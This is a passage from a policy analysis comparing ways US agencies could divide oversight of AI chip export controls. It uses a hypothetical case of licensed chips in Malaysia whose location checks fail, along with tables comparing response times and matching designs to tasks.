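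The programme also missed accidents. Laboratories often "inactivate" a germ, which means destroying its harmful effects so that others can study it safely. The programme knew of ten cases from 2003 to 2015 in which this had not fully worked. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories*, an earlier audit, found 11 more. The programme missed these partly because the reporting form did not require laboratories to identify such cases. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories had mistakenly sent live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years, though nobody fell seriously ill.

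Chip officials could easily repeat the mistake with the form. If data centres had to report how many chips missed a check but not why, BIS could not tell whether a cable had broken or a server had been stolen, no matter how many agencies received the report.

Joint programmes can also duplicate work. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Historical Program Reviews & Reports* lists an audit of overlapping federal inspections, and GAO says the departments have since dealt with some of the duplication. For AI chips, a joint programme would suit testing best. NIST and Defense could attack sample chips under one manual and publish separate results. They would need a joint staffing plan from the start because both would be competing for the same few engineers.

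Britain put an independent health and safety agency in charge of laboratories that handle germs. GAO presents this as another way to promote effective oversight, but the comparison does not show that British laboratories have fewer accidents.

### A coordinator in the White House

A White House coordinator brings departments together without taking over their legal powers. The National Cyber Director, a post Congress created in 2021, advises the President on cybersecurity and reviews the departments' cyber budgets, but cannot issue a BIS rule or order the NSA to share a secret. The head of the Super Intelligence Force will also depend on the President's support in a dispute between departments.

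Influence over budgets makes such a post stronger. The White House drug policy office can refuse to certify that a department's budget is adequate for its drug-control work, as its director, Barry McCaffrey, did with the Defense Department's budget in 1997. A chip coordinator with the same power could object if Commerce asked for no money to test location checks.

A White House coordinator can settle disputes very quickly, since one conversation with the President can end an argument that might last months in a committee. But this arrangement makes responsibility harder to trace, as happened with the November rule on rented compute. It is also poorly suited to routine work, because a White House office with 30 staff could settle a dispute over Malaysia policy but could not examine thousands of licence applications.

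### A new independent agency

The 2010 and 2025 plans to merge export-control offices would have created a new agency, but neither was mainly about AI. Two groups of senators have proposed new bodies for AI. In September 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework in which an independent body would license companies that develop advanced AI models. The framework dealt mainly with models and left chips to export controls.

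In April 2024, US senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a framework under which companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing hardware for AI would have to vet their customers and report large purchases or uses. The senators suggested that the overseer could be a new agency, an existing department such as Commerce, or an interagency body modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). Congress did not enact the framework.

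An independent agency could have members with fixed terms and a legal duty to publish its reasons, and it would have no exports to promote. It would also need its own funding, perhaps from fees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. If a chip agency charged $50 per exported chip and a million chips were exported each year, it would raise $50 million a year, but it would lose income whenever it refused a sale. Charging a fee for each application, whatever the result, would avoid this problem.

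An independent agency would take a long time to build, and a president could still make the largest decisions about China. The case for independence is stronger for a smaller body that only hears appeals. Three or five members with engineering and legal experience could decide whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had correctly interpreted a chip's location check without setting American policy on China.

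### Two thousand chips in Malaysia

A hypothetical case shows how the designs would work. BIS has licensed 2,000 chips for a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the seller is due to ship 500 more in 14 days. The chips normally respond to a landmark server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds. They stop responding for four days, and then start again with a response time of 45 milliseconds.

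The delay calculation shows only that the chips are within 4,500 km, an area that includes southern China. The data centre's operator blames a power failure and a damaged cable. That may be true, but officials cannot simply accept it. Asianet Newsable reports that US prosecutors charged three Chinese nationals in November 2025 with smuggling chips to China through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia.

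All the times below are assumptions, counted from the first odd reading:

- The responsible agency needs 3 days to decide on a temporary hold, and requests an inspection the same day.
- Malaysia's government takes 10 days to arrange the inspection, and engineers report 2 days later.
- Defense takes 10 days to agree to any step.
- A committee takes 30 days to reach consensus.
- The company appeals 5 days after a final decision against it, and whoever hears the appeal needs 30 days.

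| | Single Commerce office | Defense must concur | Committee with a lead for each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the data | BIS | BIS, with a copy to Defense | The lead agency and BIS |
| Who decides whether it is a fault | BIS | BIS and Defense together | The lead agency |
| Who suspends deliveries | BIS | BIS, once Defense agrees | The lead for a short time, the committee for longer |
| Who hears the appeal | The head of BIS | The head of BIS, with Defense's agreement | The committee |
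| Deliveries stop | Day 3 | Day 13 | Day 3 |
| Deliveries resume, if it was a fault | Day 15 | Day 25 | Day 15 |
| Final decision, if the chips have gone | Day 15 | Day 25 | Day 45 |
| Appeal decided | Day 50 | Day 70 | Day 80 |

A single office is the quickest arrangement. Under existing export rules, BIS can suspend a licence without notice, and the company can appeal to the under secretary who heads the bureau. The weakness is that if BIS engineers had misjudged the cable, the data centre would need the official who supervises them to overrule them.

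Under concurrence, the hold begins just one day before the 500 chips could leave the United States. If Defense took 12 days to answer instead of 10, the seller could ship them on day 14, before the hold began. A veto meant to make controls stricter would then have let more chips go. Congress could prevent this by letting either department stop deliveries alone and requiring both to agree before they resume. An honest data centre would still wait ten extra days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, that delay would cost $240,000 for 500 chips, far less than the harm that security officials fear from a diverted shipment. But Defense would have little reason to hurry, so the law should also limit how long it can delay an honest buyer.

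The committee is as fast as Commerce at first if it chose the lead agency when BIS issued the licence. CFIUS works roughly this way, with Treasury naming the monitoring agency once a company signs its agreement. If the committee started discussing who should lead only after the odd readings arrived, it could lose the time it needed to stop the shipment. Its later steps are slow, and 30 days for consensus may be optimistic given CFIUS's trouble with fines. The company would also have to appeal to the committee that had just ruled against it.

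Under all three designs, Malaysia decides how quickly to admit inspectors. If it took 40 days instead of 10, the final decision would come 30 days later, a longer delay than Defense's concurrence adds. An agreement with Malaysia on urgent inspections could therefore save more time than dividing the work differently in Washington. BIS could also order a video check of serial numbers on the first day, though a determined smuggler might fake one.

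### Matching designs to the eight jobs

No single design suits every job. Some need one quick decision, and others need a second opinion or work that two agencies can share.

| Job | Most suitable design | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the chips covered | Commerce leads and must consult | Thresholds need regular revision, and Congress should know whom to blame |
| Write the technical standard | NIST leads and must consult | Chipmakers need one specification that outsiders can criticise |
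| Test designs | Joint programme | Two teams can find different flaws under the same rules |
| License exports | Committee with votes and deadlines | The departments have different evidence about a buyer, and a vote ends the dispute |
| Receive the data | One office, with access for other agencies | More copies mean more places to steal them from |
| Hold the keys | Several holders who approve actions together | One thief or one official should not be able to shut down chips |
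| Investigate and punish | A lead for each case | Fraud, smuggling and hardware attacks need different skills |
| Negotiate with allies | White House coordinator, with State doing the daily work | A deal may involve trade, defence and intelligence at once |

Licensing already follows the suggested design. Receiving data needs the most care, because a single office can better protect the data from theft but could withhold bad news. Defense and the department's inspector general should therefore be able to see the raw readings without asking BIS. Who holds the keys matters only if a government adopts operating licences or controls the firmware.

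Combining designs can also cause delays. The Malaysia case could be held up for days each time one agency hands it to another, so the law would need to name one official who can stop deliveries at once.

### An executive order or a statute?

A president can set up a committee or a coordinator by executive order in a day, and a later president can abolish it just as quickly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report very large computing clusters, equal to roughly 100,000 H100s. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to collect these reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule.

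White House posts are just as easy to remove. President Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, eliminated the job of cybersecurity coordinator in May 2018. Congress responded by passing a law that created the National Cyber Director. Only Congress can abolish that post, though a president can leave it empty or ignore its holder.

A statute can give an interagency committee clearer authority, as it did for CFIUS. President Ford created the committee by executive order in 1975 to monitor foreign investment. In 1988 Congress gave the President power to block a purchase that threatened national security, and the President delegated the investigations to the committee. Only in 2007 did Congress write the committee into law and give it explicit authority to impose conditions on purchases. Until then, the committee had relied on the government's general power to sign contracts for agreements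 that set such conditions. Treasury officials think the new authority partly explains why the number of agreements grew afterwards.

An executive order can also test an arrangement before Congress makes it law. In 2023 President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese technology, and Treasury wrote the rules. Congress put the scheme into law through the defence act of December 2025. Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026) reports that the act authorises $150 million and requires implementation within 450 days, by 13 March 2027. The act also adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the technologies covered. Congress still has to provide the money, but a later president who wanted to end the scheme would have to persuade Congress to repeal it.

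The interagency votes on chip licences still rest largely on President Clinton's 1995 executive order, so a president could take away the Defense Department's right to appeal without asking Congress. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a duty that no executive order could cancel, but it would not put a committee or an appeals panel into law. If a president added either by order, the next president could remove it.

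Most US agencies must invite public comment before they change a rule, which slows them down. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't have to do this for its export rules, so companies and other departments may get little warning of a change.

Congress should leave technical details such as chip thresholds and signal speeds to regulations, which are easier to correct than statutes. The law could name the agency that decides, set time limits and specify who hears appeals. These provisions would not make an administration put effort into the work, though. CFIUS, for example, made about half as many site visits in 2025 as in 2024, under essentially the same statute.
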